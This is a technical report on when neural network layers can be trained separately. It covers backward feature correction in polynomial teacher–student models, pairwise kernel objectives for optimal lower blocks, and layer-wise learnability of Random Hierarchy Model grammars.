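The theory uses a teacher–student setting. A teacher network with hidden weights labels every input, and a student network has to learn the same function from these examples. A perfect solution therefore exists, so any remaining error comes from training.

Both networks use squaring as their nonlinear function. The first layer squares each input number and subtracts the average, so it has nothing to learn. Every later layer computes weighted sums of what earlier layers produced and squares them. Squaring doubles the degree of a polynomial, so layer 2 produces polynomials of degree 4, layer 3 of degree 8 and layer 10 of degree 1,024. The label is a weighted total over all the layers:

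y = α₂ · (sum of layer 2's outputs) + α₃ · (sum of layer 3's outputs) + … + α_L · (sum of layer L's outputs)

Here α₂ is 1 and the later weights get smaller and smaller.

Learning such a polynomial in one step is hard because it can have so many terms. A general polynomial of degree 8 in 100 variables has about 352 billion coefficients, while one of degree 2 has 5,151. A network that learns the polynomial one layer at a time only has to find quadratic functions of features it has already learned, but this works only if those features are accurate.

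### What a lower layer learns on its own

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the difficulty with short polynomials. Take a target of the same kind:

y = x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Two trainable layers are enough to compute this polynomial. The lower layer should produce the feature x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. The upper layer can then add x₃², which it receives through a skip link (a direct connection from an earlier layer), and square the result.

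Now train the lower layer alone, and suppose it can produce any polynomial of degree 4. It can't represent the eighth powers inside the squared term, but it can imitate them, because x₁⁸ is large whenever x₁⁴ is large. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the polynomial of degree 4 closest to x⁸ is

210x⁴ − 840x² + 315

Replacing every term of the target with its closest match in this way shows what the lower layer learns:

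23.4x₁⁴ + 87.6x₂⁴ + 14.4x₁²x₂² + smaller terms of degree 4 + terms of lower degree

The ratio of the first two coefficients should be 2 but is 3.7, and the product x₁²x₂² shouldn't be there. This is still the best possible solution to the lower layer's own problem, so more data or longer training wouldn't change it.

The error then passes to the upper layer. If that layer receives this one feature, frozen, and squares it, the coefficient of x₂⁸ is 14 times that of x₁⁸ instead of 4 times, and the result contains an x₁⁶x₂² term that the target doesn't have. The upper layer can rescale the feature, but that multiplies all of the feature's coefficients by the same factor, so it can't correct either error. The lower layer is therefore not an optimal lower block for this upper layer.

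The feature is wrong, and the layers above are too limited to correct it. Unlike in information collapse in ResNets, no information has been lost, because the skip links still give later layers access to the original inputs.

### How the upper layer corrects the lower one

In end-to-end training, the lower layer has to fit only what the upper layer doesn't already account for. If the upper layer accounts for 90% of the squared term, the distortion of the lower layer shrinks to a tenth:

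| Share of the squared term the upper layer accounts for | Coefficient of x₁⁴ | Coefficient of x₂⁴ | Coefficient of x₁²x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 87.6 | 14.4 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 10.56 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 1.22 | 2.86 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 1.02 | 2.09 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

There is a circularity here, because the upper layer needs a good feature from the lower layer before it can account for much of the squared term. Allen-Zhu and Li break the circle by requiring the higher-order term to be small from the start. They explain the process with a second target,

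y = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²]

where α is a small number.

"Backward Feature Correction" reports that, for some input distributions, the lower layer trained alone learns (x₁² + αx₃²)² instead of x₁⁴, and makes the matching mistake for x₂. The upper layer builds its term from these slightly wrong features. Because that term is multiplied by α, an error of size α in the features causes an error of only about α² in the output.

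When α = 0.01 and x₁ = x₃ = 1, the correct upper term in the first half of the target is 0.01 × (1 + 1)² = 0.04. Before the upper layer trains, this whole amount is signal that the lower layer can't represent. The upper layer then learns 0.01 × (1.01² + 1)² ≈ 0.0408, which leaves a discrepancy of only 0.0008. With so little of that signal left to fit, the lower layer can improve its feature to about (x₁² + α²x₃²)², which reduces the error inside the parentheses from 0.01 to 0.0001. When the upper layer uses the better feature, the discrepancy falls to 0.000008. Each round improves both layers, and the error can become as small as we like.

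Allen-Zhu and Li call the upward half of this loop forward feature learning and the downward half backward feature correction. Sequential layer-wise training has only the upward half. They illustrate the resulting limit with a two-step method for a related family of targets, F(x) + αG(F(x)). The first step learns a version of F with an error of about α. The second step uses that version as an input to learn the whole target. The output error stops falling at about α², because the second step doesn't improve the learned version of F.

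### Equal losses, unequal features

The same target contains another trap. A lower layer with two units could fit x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ perfectly without computing x₁⁴ or x₂⁴ separately, because

⅕(x₁² + 2x₂²)² + ⅕(2x₁² − x₂²)² = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴

The two squares on the left have the same sum as the two terms on the right, so the local loss is the same for both solutions. But the upper layer needs x₁⁴ by itself to combine with x₃, and it can't get that from the two squares. Both contain x₁²x₂², and the only combinations that cancel this term are multiples of their sum, which also contain x₂⁴.

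Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this problem by making the student much wider than the teacher. Its lower layer then has many units of the form (ax₁² + bx₂²)², with coefficients a and b that behave like random numbers. Three such units are normally enough to recover x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ separately, because their expansions contain only three different products (x₁⁴, x₁²x₂² and x₂⁴). Width gives the upper layer a richer set of features, but removing the unwanted x₃² from the lower layer's features still requires backward feature correction.

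### The theorem and its conditions

Let d be the number of inputs. The main theorem states that, for any target error ε between 0 and 1, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (training on small random samples) finds a student whose mean squared error is at most ε². It succeeds with probability at least 0.99. The number of training examples and the running time are polynomial in d/ε, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of it. The theorem has several conditions:

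- The number of layers L grows more slowly than log log d.
- Each layer contributes much less to the label than the one below it. In the simplified form of the theorem, α_{ℓ+1}/α_ℓ is at most d^(−1/C^ℓ) for some constant C. Allen-Zhu and Li call this an information gap.
- The teacher's layers are narrow, get no wider with depth, and never stretch or squash any direction too much.
- From layer 3 on, every layer takes input from the layer directly below it, none from the layer below that, and some from at least one layer further back.
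- The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution or one of certain mixtures of Gaussians.

The skip links help identify the weights by allowing the proof to match the student to the teacher one degree at a time, starting with the highest-degree terms, which can come only from the layer directly below.

The gap condition is less severe than it looks. With a million inputs and C = 3, the smallest value the theorem allows, layer 3 can contribute at most about 0.22 times as much as layer 2, and layer 4 at most 0.6 times as much as layer 3. The width limit is much stricter. With the same constants, the teacher's layer 2 can have only one unit unless there are at least 2⁸¹ inputs. The depth condition also describes growth, since log₂ log₂ d doesn't reach 10 until d is 2¹⁰²⁴. So the theorem describes how the resources needed for learning grow with problem size, not any network someone might train.

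A second theorem describes the correction itself. Suppose the first ℓ layers have reached an error of ε on the whole target. Then the squared error in the features of any layer ℓ′ among them is, up to constant factors and a rotation of the features, at most

(α²_{ℓ+1} + ε²) / α²_{ℓ′}

For example, suppose the layers' weights are α₂ = 1, α₃ = 0.1 and α₄ = 0.01. While only layer 2 is training, the error can't fall much below the size of layer 3's contribution, so the bound on layer 2's squared feature error is around 0.01. When layer 3 trains as well, the bound falls to around 0.0001, so learning in the higher layer improves the features in layer 2.

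This holds only for networks that training reaches. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that other networks with an equally low loss could have quite different features, so their proof tracks the weights during training and shows that they never reach those solutions.

Their algorithm differs from ordinary training in a few ways that make the proof easier. It keeps a compact copy of each layer's features and penalises differences between the copy and the full layer. It also starts training the layers in stages, from the bottom up. They call this "layerwise pre-training", but unlike the sequential training in earlier sections, it never freezes a layer. Layers already in training keep learning from the loss on the whole output, so in this report's terms the method is end-to-end training with a staggered start.

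The information gap has a natural meaning in two-class classification, where α_ℓ is roughly the share of inputs that a network with ℓ layers classifies correctly and one with ℓ − 1 layers doesn't. Allen-Zhu and Li think real images have such a gap, since simple networks already classify most of CIFAR-10 correctly and each extra layer improves accuracy by less. They also cite their earlier experiments, in which networks failed to learn layered targets without the gap.

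### Experiments on image classifiers

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for backward feature correction in real networks. In one experiment, they trained only the first convolutional layer of AlexNet for 80 passes over the data and left the other four at their random starting weights. By the end, the first layer's filters had stopped changing noticeably. They then trained all five layers together for another 120 passes, after which pictures of the first layer's filters showed clearer patterns. This evidence is only visual, and random layers above the first are a poor substitute for an auxiliary head.

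A second set of experiments compared layer-wise with joint training on CIFAR images, using VGG-13, VGG-19 and residual networks with 22 and 34 layers at several widths. In both methods, each phase added one convolutional layer, or one residual unit of two layers, with a new linear head, and then trained for 120 passes over the data. The only difference was that layer-wise training froze the earlier layers, while joint training kept updating them.

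Layer-wise training was already behind joint training at the second hidden layer. In moderately wide networks, with 64 feature maps, its test accuracy stopped improving after a depth of about three. The wider networks that Belilovsky and colleagues trained layer by layer on ImageNet kept improving at greater depths.

The most informative experiment used WideResNet-34-5, a residual network with 34 layers, each five times the usual width, on CIFAR-100. Allen-Zhu and Li first trained only the lower part of the network. They then froze some or all of those layers and trained the rest of the network from random weights. This is close to a direct test of whether the frozen layers form an optimal lower block. The table arranges their results by how many layers they froze and how many layers above the frozen ones had taken part in the first stage:

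| Layers frozen | No later layers | 2 later layers | 4 later layers | 6 later layers | 8 later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 79.6% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 72.7% | 74.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| 9 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 75.2% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| 13 | 72.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% |

Training all the layers together gave between 79.0% and 79.9% accuracy. Freezing the first layer barely lowered accuracy, even when that layer had trained alone. Freezing nine layers that had trained without any later layers lowered it by about 9.5 points, and including eight later layers in the first stage recovered nearly all of that. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the correction has to reach back through at least eight layers for the best accuracy. The frozen layers had trained jointly with one another, so this experiment measures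 the effect of cutting the network in one place, whereas training every layer separately cuts it in many.

They describe the correction as local because the lower layers' weights hardly need to change. The weights before and after correction had an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.97, while their correlation with the random starting weights was at most 0.13. However, joint training in this comparison included a penalty that kept the lower weights close to their earlier values. The result shows that a good solution exists near the layer-wise one, but not that ordinary training would find that solution.

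The experiments also do not identify the cause of the gap. The same results would arise if lower layers imitated a signal too complex for them, discarded information, or overfit the training images. The polynomial theory gives one mechanism, but we can be sure it operates only in the polynomial setting.

### What the paper proves about other methods

For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that some methods can't learn their polynomials efficiently. One is the kernel method, which predicts a label by comparing a new input with every training example, using a measure of similarity chosen in advance. For at least 99% of the targets in one family of teachers, a kernel method with N training examples has a substantial error whenever

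N ≤ (1/1000) × (the number of ways to choose 2^(L−1) of the d inputs)

When the number of layers increases with d, this threshold grows faster than any fixed power of d. The paper proves similar limits for linear regression on any features chosen in advance, and for two-layer networks whose activation functions are polynomials of limited degree.

These bounds also concern growth rates. The kernel bound requires L to be at most (log log d)/100, so even with three layers, log log d must be at least 300. For a million inputs, it is less than 5. For more practical evidence, Allen-Zhu and Li trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. A residual network with the activation z + 0.1z² reached 94.7% accuracy, an otherwise similar network with ReLU units reached 96.3%, and the best kernel method they list reached 89.8%. The kernel method took about 1,000 GPU hours and the networks about three.

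There is no such bound for layer-wise training. The kernel proof relies on the features being fixed before the method sees any labels. With N examples, a kernel method can only combine N fixed functions, and those combinations can come close to only a few of the huge number of nearly unrelated targets in the family. Layer-wise training uses the labels to choose its features, so this argument doesn't limit what it can learn.

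The paper's claims about layer-wise training are correspondingly weaker. Allen-Zhu and Li write that a sequence of kernel steps without backward correction is "unlikely" to recover the target accurately, and that they know of no other simple algorithm that learns these targets as efficiently. In the abstract of the 2023 conference version, *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), they list layer-wise training among the methods not known to be efficient for these targets. They claim proofs of failure only for "several non-hierarchical learners", such as kernel methods.

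They also use "layer-wise training" more narrowly than most of the field, to mean training a layer with all later layers set to zero. They classify methods with deep auxiliary networks as a form of hierarchical learning, because the extra layers can correct the layer beneath them. A proof that layer-wise training fails in their sense therefore wouldn't rule out the deeper heads that Belilovsky and colleagues used. A proof that did would need to limit the size of the head, since a full-sized head removes the mismatch.

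Some later work overlooks this distinction. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) refers readers to Allen-Zhu and Li for "an example where layerwise training fails". Layer-wise training has a plausible reason to fail on that example, and nobody has shown that it succeeds, but whether it can learn these polynomials efficiently still appears to be an open question.

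The same paper, by Ren and colleagues, still helps explain what goes wrong. It proposes three conditions under which a network can learn a layered target one layer at a time. One is that the signal a lower layer receives from the labels must be "clean", meaning the layer won't overfit the part of the target that belongs to higher layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's polynomials violate this condition. But the paper presents its conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so violating one doesn't prove that layer-wise training must fail.

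The condition depends on the training method as well as the target, because restricting what each layer can compute may keep the signal clean. Ren and colleagues use this to prove that layer-wise training succeeds on a different kind of layered target, which a later section covers.

Another theoretical paper, *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026), lists its assumption of layer-wise training as a limitation. It gives a different reason to expect joint training to do better. Training a lower layer until its loss stops falling can waste data on tiny improvements, while in joint training the layers above can use its features as soon as they are good enough.

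## A network split in two, with a proof that the first part can be trained alone

In Allen-Zhu and Li's polynomials, a lower layer trained alone goes wrong because the layers above it still have to compute something complicated. Duan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper defined the set of optimal lower blocks, by contrast studied networks with only one linear layer after the first block. They gave a condition that makes the first block optimal for the whole network and doesn't involve the last layer's weights, so the block can be trained alone. The block must make its representations of any two training examples from different classes as different as possible. For some networks this is enough, but others also need a second condition.

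### Kernels and the setting

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The kernel here takes the representations h and h′ of two examples, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products:

k(x, x′) = h · h′

For h = (1, 0) and h′ = (0.6, 0.8), k is 0.6. If both vectors have length 1, k lies between −1 (opposite directions) and 1 (the same direction), and it determines the distance between them:

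‖h − h′‖² = 2 − 2k(x, x′)

In the example, the squared distance is 0.8, so the distance is 0.89. Lowering k is the same as moving the two representations apart. The similarity k changes as the block trains because it depends on the block's output, whereas the kernel methods that Allen-Zhu and Li proved inefficient use a similarity fixed in advance.

The output module consists of the last linear layer and the nonlinearity φ just before it. The input module F₁ is everything else. With h = φ(F₁(x)), the network's score is f(x) = w · h + b, and a positive score means the first of two classes, which we can call +. Duan and colleagues make these assumptions:

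- There are two classes.
- The loss is an average over the training examples. For a + example, the loss never rises as the score rises, and for a − example it never falls. Cross-entropy qualifies, with ln(1 + e^(−f)) and ln(1 + e^f), and so does the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f) and max(0, 1 + f).
- The loss may include a penalty on w, which must not decrease as w gets longer.
- φ always produces vectors of the same length. In practice one divides each vector by its length, which made no significant difference to accuracy.
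- The input module can have any architecture, but it has to meet the condition on every training pair.

Without the penalty, w can grow without limit, so any representation that a linear layer can separate allows a cross-entropy as close to zero as we like. The loss would then give no reason to prefer one separable representation to another.

### Why pairs determine the lowest loss

Take one example from each class, with representations h₊ and h₋ of length 1. The bias b shifts both scores equally, so w can only help by increasing the difference between them, w · (h₊ − h₋). For a given length of w, the difference is largest when w points along h₊ − h₋, and it then equals ‖w‖ √(2 − 2k). With w of length 1 and the bias set so that the two scores are equal and opposite, the best results are:

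| Similarity k | Distance | Scores | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | ±0.45 | 0.494 |
| 0 | 1.41 | ±0.71 | 0.401 |
| −1 | 2 | ±1 | 0.313 |

The lowest loss depends on the representations only through k, and it falls as k falls.

For many examples, the proof compares a candidate block with an arbitrary network. Let D be the greatest distance that φ allows between two representations.

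1. In the rival network, find the + example with the highest score and the − example with the lowest. If every example scored as well as the best one in its class, the rival's loss could only fall. This gives a lower bound on its loss.
2. The representations of these two examples are at most D apart. Now take two vectors exactly D apart. Some weight vector as long as the rival's scores the first at least as high as the rival's best + example, and the second at least as low as its best − example. To find it, place the weight vector in the plane of the two vectors, at the same angle from the second as in the rival network. The wider separation brings it at least as close to the first. (If this places it between the two, point it straight at the first instead.)
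3. Let the candidate block map every + example to the first vector and every − example to the second. Every example then gets these scores, with the same bias and the same penalty, so the candidate's loss is no higher than the rival's.

Since the rival was arbitrary, the candidate is an optimal lower block.

### When pushing classes apart is not enough

Step 3 requires the two classes to be D apart and each class to occupy a single point. The 2020 theorem requires only the first condition, but the first implies the second if φ is the tanh function scaled to length 1. Two such vectors are farthest apart when they are opposites, and each vector has only one opposite. So if every cat is opposite to every dog, all the cats must be at the same point, and so must all the dogs.

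With ReLU it doesn't follow. ReLU outputs are never negative, so k can't fall below 0, and any two vectors at right angles are as far apart as possible. Suppose the layer has four units and the training set has two cats and two dogs:

| Block | Cats | Dogs | Shortest w giving scores of ±1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0) | (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |
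| Together | both (1,0,0,0) | both (0,0,1,0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.41 |

In both blocks every cat–dog pair has k = 0, so both meet the theorem's condition. But the first block needs a longer w, so its hinge objective is higher when there is a small penalty on length. If w has length at most 1, the best cross-entropy is 0.474 for the first block and 0.401 for the second. The theorem as stated is therefore too broad. In the proof, the worst-scoring example of each class is fixed before w is chosen, but which example scores worst depends on w.

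For ReLU networks, then, training also has to pull examples of the same class together. Duan and colleagues did this in their ReLU experiments, so the gap in the proof doesn't undermine their results. For each batch, they compared its table of similarities with a target table that has the highest possible value for same-class pairs and the lowest for all other pairs.

Two related theorems require both conditions. *On Kernel Method-Based Connectionist Models and Supervised Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2018) proves one for the hinge loss plus a penalty τ‖w‖. It assumes that the best network gives at least one example of each class zero hinge loss, and that τ is small enough. When similarities lie between 0 and 1 and the classes are of equal size, τ must be below 0.71.

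Duan, Chang and Príncipe (2021), in *Labels, Information, and Computation*, instead limit the length of w to 1/r, where r is the length of φ's output. Every score then lies between −1 and 1, so the hinge loss is linear in the score. Their theorem shows that the optimal lower blocks for the expected loss on new data are exactly those that map each class to one point, with the two points as far apart as possible. The theorem assumes that the input module can do this, and that every block that doesn't map each class to its own point produces more than four distinct representations.

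### Matching end-to-end training

Duan and colleagues first tested the idea on 1,000 random inputs of 32 numbers each, with random labels from ten classes. The input module ended in two tanh units, so they could plot each representation as a point on a circle. They trained one copy of the network end to end and another in two parts, using an objective that only pushed classes apart. With enough training, the plots showed both input modules computing the same function on the training data. The comparison was visual, and the theorem, which is for two classes, doesn't cover this ten-class test. Because the labels were random, the result concerns only how well the network fits its training set.

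A second test used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The researchers stopped training the input module at different points and trained the output layer on each version. Accuracy generally rose with the pairwise objective, and the relationship was almost perfect at high accuracy. So, at least on this easy dataset, the objective correctly ranked versions of the input module by accuracy when it was near its optimum.

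On image classification the two methods were about equal:

| Network and dataset | Trained in two parts | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 with ReLU, MNIST | 99.35–99.42% | 99.33% |
| LeNet-5 with tanh, MNIST | 99.11–99.27% | 99.32% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.93% | 94.91% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 95.73% | 95.87% |

The ranges cover different pairwise objectives. In every case the input module was the whole network except its last layer, and it was trained by ordinary backpropagation through all its layers. This split therefore provides almost none of the memory savings that make layer-wise training attractive.

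Splitting the network changes what the labels are needed for. To train the input module, one only needs to know whether two images share a class. After it was trained on such pairs from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, one labelled image per class was enough to train the output layer to 94.88% accuracy. End-to-end training with 50 labelled images reached just over 20%, but without the pair information. That information already sorts the images into ten groups, so if the input module maps each group close to one point, one labelled image can identify the group's class.

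The 2021 paper by Duan and colleagues repeated this five times per setting. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with ten labelled images averaged 94.24% accuracy, against 94.19% for end-to-end training with all the labels. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 73.98% with 100 labelled images, against 74.18% for end-to-end training. However, its input module trained for 2,200 passes over the data, compared with 350 for the end-to-end network. These runs drew new pairs from the full training set in every pass. With a fixed set of 100,000 pairs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 91.00%.

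They also proved that a better input module reduces the number of labelled examples the output layer needs. Their bound on the output layer's error is proportional to the length of w divided by the square root of the number of labelled examples. In the cat and dog example, the spread-out block needs a w 1.41 times as long, so it needs twice as many labelled examples for the same bound.

### Where the guarantee ends

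The 2020 theorem covers only the training loss, so a block could satisfy it by memorising the training images and sending each one to its class's point, even if it handled new images badly.

The guarantee also depends on the last module being linear, as the three-bit example shows. Suppose the bits are coded as ±1 and the layer's output is scaled to length 1. If the layer passes on x₁ and x₂, the average similarity is 0 both for pairs from the same class and for pairs from different classes, so these bits appear useless under the pairwise objective. If it passes on x₃ and x₁, the averages are 0.18 and −0.18. Training on this objective therefore selects x₃, as training with the linear head did. That is the right choice for a linear output layer but the wrong one for more powerful later layers.

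Having more than two classes causes a further difficulty, because three or more vectors can't all be opposite to one another. For c classes, the lowest similarity that every pair can share is −1/(c − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes. ReLU avoids this problem, since ten vectors can all be at right angles if the layer has at least ten units. The 2021 paper treats several classes as a set of one-against-the-rest problems, but its 2023 journal version still leaves a proof for future work.

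For networks with more than two modules, Duan and colleagues (2018) work downward from the output. The last layer's loss gives a pairwise objective for everything beneath it. The next layer down becomes the output module, with that pairwise objective as its loss, and a second theorem supplies an objective for the layers below. The argument requires every layer after the first to be linear on top of a fixed feature map with bounded similarities. It also requires the best solution to have no zero weight vectors, and at least one pair from different classes to reach its target exactly.

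The larger obstacle is that every module has essentially the same target, to put each class on a single point. To reach it, the first module would have to separate the training data completely, leaving the later ones nothing to do. A thin layer can't do that on real images. Duan and Príncipe point out in their survey that the theory matches the local objective to the overall loss only at the minimum, so a module too small to get near that minimum may learn something unsuitable.

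Kulkarni and Karande (2017) had already tested this target, without a proof, in *Layer-wise training of deep networks using kernel similarity*. They trained each layer so that similarities approached 1 within a class and 0 between classes. Networks with one or two such layers performed comparably to networks trained with backpropagation on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10, where the comparison used small fully connected networks. In Wang and colleagues' ResNet-32, a contrastive loss with a similar aim did worse as the number of blocks increased.

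### Other methods with guarantees

Duan and Príncipe survey alternatives to end-to-end training that they consider provably optimal, allowing some flexibility in what "optimal" means. The pairwise theorem concerns reaching the lowest loss. For target propagation, which computes its targets through a learned approximate inverse of the module above, the guarantees mostly concern single training steps. If the inverse is exact and the module above is a linear layer on a simple nonlinearity, the update points within 90 degrees of the true gradient under some further mild assumptions. A small enough step in that direction lowers the loss, but this doesn't show that training ends at the best network.

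In reported results on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, target propagation reached 76.0% accuracy, against 75.6% for backpropagation. A third approach, synthetic gradients, trains a small extra model to predict the gradient that a module would have received. It reached 74.8%, against 76.9% for backpropagation. Only methods with local objectives matched backpropagation on large networks, and the proofs cover few of them. The survey found no concrete optimality guarantee for Belilovsky and colleagues' auxiliary classifiers. It also lists a method that trains a VGG-type network one layer at a time, using a pairwise loss and a local classifier. That method reached 96.03% on CIFAR-10, against 94.98% for end-to-end training, but had no theory to explain the result.

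## Hierarchical targets that can be learned one layer at a time

The pairwise theorem of Duan and colleagues covers a network split just before its last linear layer. In 2026, theorists found targets that a deep network can learn with every layer trained separately. These targets have several levels, and the label carries information about each. Ren and colleagues give the most complete proof, for tasks called Random Hierarchy Models.

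### A small grammar

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced these models to study how many examples a network needs when its data consist of parts made of smaller parts. Each model is a kind of grammar. A label generates a group of s symbols, each of those generates s symbols on the level below, and so on for L levels. The lowest level is the input, which has d = s^L symbols. Every symbol has m rules for what it can generate, and the model picks one at random. Groups that the same symbol can generate are called synonyms.

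Here is a grammar with two labels, + and −, two levels and groups of three:

| Symbol | Groups it can generate |
|---|---|
| + | EEE, EEO, EOE, OEE |
| − | OOO, OOE, OEO, EOO |
| E | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| O | 111, 100, 010, 001 |

For the label +, the model might generate EOE and then replace the three symbols with 011, 100 and 000. The network receives the nine bits 011100000 and the label +, but never the symbols E and O. The label + always generates at least two Es, and E always generates an even number of ones, so the network has to learn a majority vote over the parities of the three groups. Each group appears only once in the table, so anyone who knew the rules could work back from the bits to the label.

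### What the label reveals to the first layer

The first three bits alone are correlated with the label, because three of the four rules for + start with E, but only one of the four rules for − does. If both labels are equally common and the first group is 011, the label is + with probability 0.75. The same holds for 000, 101 and 110, because the choice among E's four groups doesn't depend on the label. For O's four groups, the probability of + is 0.25.

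A layer that predicts the label from three bits as well as possible therefore gives one output for all of E's groups and another for all of O's. It has learned the lower rules without any examples of E or O. Its own accuracy is only 75%, but it is an optimal lower block because a second layer that receives its outputs for all three groups can take the majority and reach 100%.

The grammar meets all three of Ren and colleagues' conditions for layer-wise learning:

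- **Correlation.** The label must be correlated with the lower-level parts. Suppose + instead generated the groups with an odd number of Es (EEE, EOO, OEO and OOE). Two of the four rules for each label would then start with E, every group of three bits would leave the odds at 50:50, and the first layer would have nothing to learn.
- **Clean signal.** The layer must not distort its features by imitating the rules of higher levels. That can't happen here, because once we know that a group came from E, its exact bits reveal nothing more about the label.
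- **Weak identifiability.** A layer that fits the label must end up with features that later layers can use, though not with any particular ones. The outputs 0.75 and 0.25 serve as well as E and O because they differ. If two middle symbols gave the same probability for every label, the layer would merge them, and later layers couldn't separate them again.

### From one layer to the next

Ren and colleagues use a convolutional network with one layer for each level of the grammar. They train the layers sequentially from the input upward, with fresh examples for each. Each layer predicts the label from the first group at its level, using squared error and a penalty on large weights. A layer needs no auxiliary head because its output has one number per label. Each layer applies fixed random functions to its input, and only the linear map on top of them is trained, so each stage is a convex problem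 that gradient descent solves.

The proof is an induction. It assumes that the representations entering a layer form clusters, with all versions of one symbol close together and different symbols far apart. This is true of the input, where each symbol has its own fixed code. It then shows that the layer's outputs also form clusters, now one for each symbol of the level above:

1. The random functions give each group of symbols a code. The similarity between two codes is about exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between the groups' representations and σ is a width chosen in advance. If different groups are at least 4σ apart, their similarity is at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. Two versions of the same group at a distance of σ/10 have a similarity of 0.995.
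2. Because different groups have almost unrelated codes, the linear map behaves like a lookup table. Once the outputs are rescaled to sum to 1, they are close to the share of each label among the training examples that contain that group.
3. With enough examples, these shares approach the true probabilities, which are equal for synonyms and different for other groups. The outputs therefore form clusters again.

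Small errors don't build up, because the first step nearly erases them. With ten symbols, ten rules per symbol and equally common groups, making one layer a thousand times more accurate (an error of 0.00001 instead of 0.01) requires the layer below to be only about 1.3 times more accurate. Belilovsky and colleagues had to assume that training is stable when its input changes slightly, but for these grammars the clusters provide that stability.

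### How many examples it takes

In the small grammar, 150 examples contain each of the eight first groups about 19 times. The measured share of + for a group would typically be off by about 0.1, which is accurate enough to tell 0.75 from 0.25. Adding another majority level at the top changes these probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. The difference is then half as large, so the layer needs four times as many examples to detect it equally well. In general, with m rules per symbol (four here), each extra level shrinks the difference by a factor of about √m and multiplies the number of examples needed by about m.

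The theorem by Ren and colleagues makes this precise under the following assumptions:

- There are V labels and V symbols on every level. Each has exactly m rules, and no group has two possible sources.
- Every group that can occur in the first position does so with at least 1/κ of the probability it would have if all were equally common.
- At level l, counting down from the label, the lists of label probabilities for two groups that aren't synonyms are at least K·m^(−l/2) apart.

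The network then learns the grammar with any chosen probability of success below 1. The number of examples it needs is at most m^L/K² times a polynomial in κ, m, V, s and L, and its width and number of training steps are polynomial too. Ren and colleagues show that randomly drawn rules satisfy the assumptions with high probability if each symbol is equally common in the first position, V and m grow like log d, and L grows no faster than log d / log log d. If s also grows like log d, the extra factors in the number of examples grow more slowly than any fixed power of d, and m^L itself is at most polynomial in d. The extra factors matter a great deal for small problems. One of them, V²m², is 10,000 for ten symbols with ten rules each.

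In experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, deep convolutional networks trained end to end needed about m^L examples per class, while two-layer networks needed a number proportional to the number of possible inputs. For the small grammar with a third level, m^L is about 128, and there are about 134 million possible inputs. Ren and colleagues prove that the deep network succeeds, but nobody has proved that every shallow network fails.

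Cagnetta and colleagues also found that the same training set size was enough for end-to-end networks to learn to treat synonyms alike at every level. The theorem may explain why. The bottom layer needs the most examples, so a training set large enough for that layer is large enough for the other layers.

### Why the hidden polynomials are different

Allen-Zhu and Li's polynomials fail only the clean-signal condition, according to Ren and colleagues. A second target in their paper is a useful comparison because it also adds higher-order terms to lower ones. A small case is

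y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

where each x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the lower layer can compute only products of two inputs. Multiplying the last term by x₁x₂ gives x₃x₄, which averages to zero, and the same happens with every other pair. The last term is therefore uncorrelated with everything the lower layer can compute, and the layer's best fit is exactly x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The higher term acts as noise, which more data will average out.

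In the polynomials that need backward feature correction, by contrast, the higher term is correlated with what the lower layer can compute, and no amount of data averages it out. The two sets of results are compatible because in both, a layer trained alone learns whatever part of the label it can predict. That part depends only on the right features in the grammar and the sum of products, but in the polynomials it also includes an approximation of the higher term. Ren and colleagues argue only informally that layer-wise training learns the sum of products.

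### Training data that label the parts

A clean signal is easiest to get when the data include the intermediate features. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* studies a similar case, in which every training example comes with all of its labels. For example, a photograph of a car would also be labeled "wheel", "window" and "curved line". The simplest labels are threshold functions of the input, meaning that a low-degree polynomial of the input is positive when the label applies and negative when it doesn't. Each further label is a threshold function of simpler labels. The training algorithm isn't given any information about which labels are the simple ones.

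Each layer of the residual network adds a correction to the current score for every label. These scores are both the network's predictions so far and the next layer's input, so every layer learns features and refines the prediction. While one layer trains, the later ones pass its output through unchanged, so the loss at the network's output is also that layer's local loss. As in Ren and colleagues' network, the only trained part of each layer is a linear map on top of fixed random functions.

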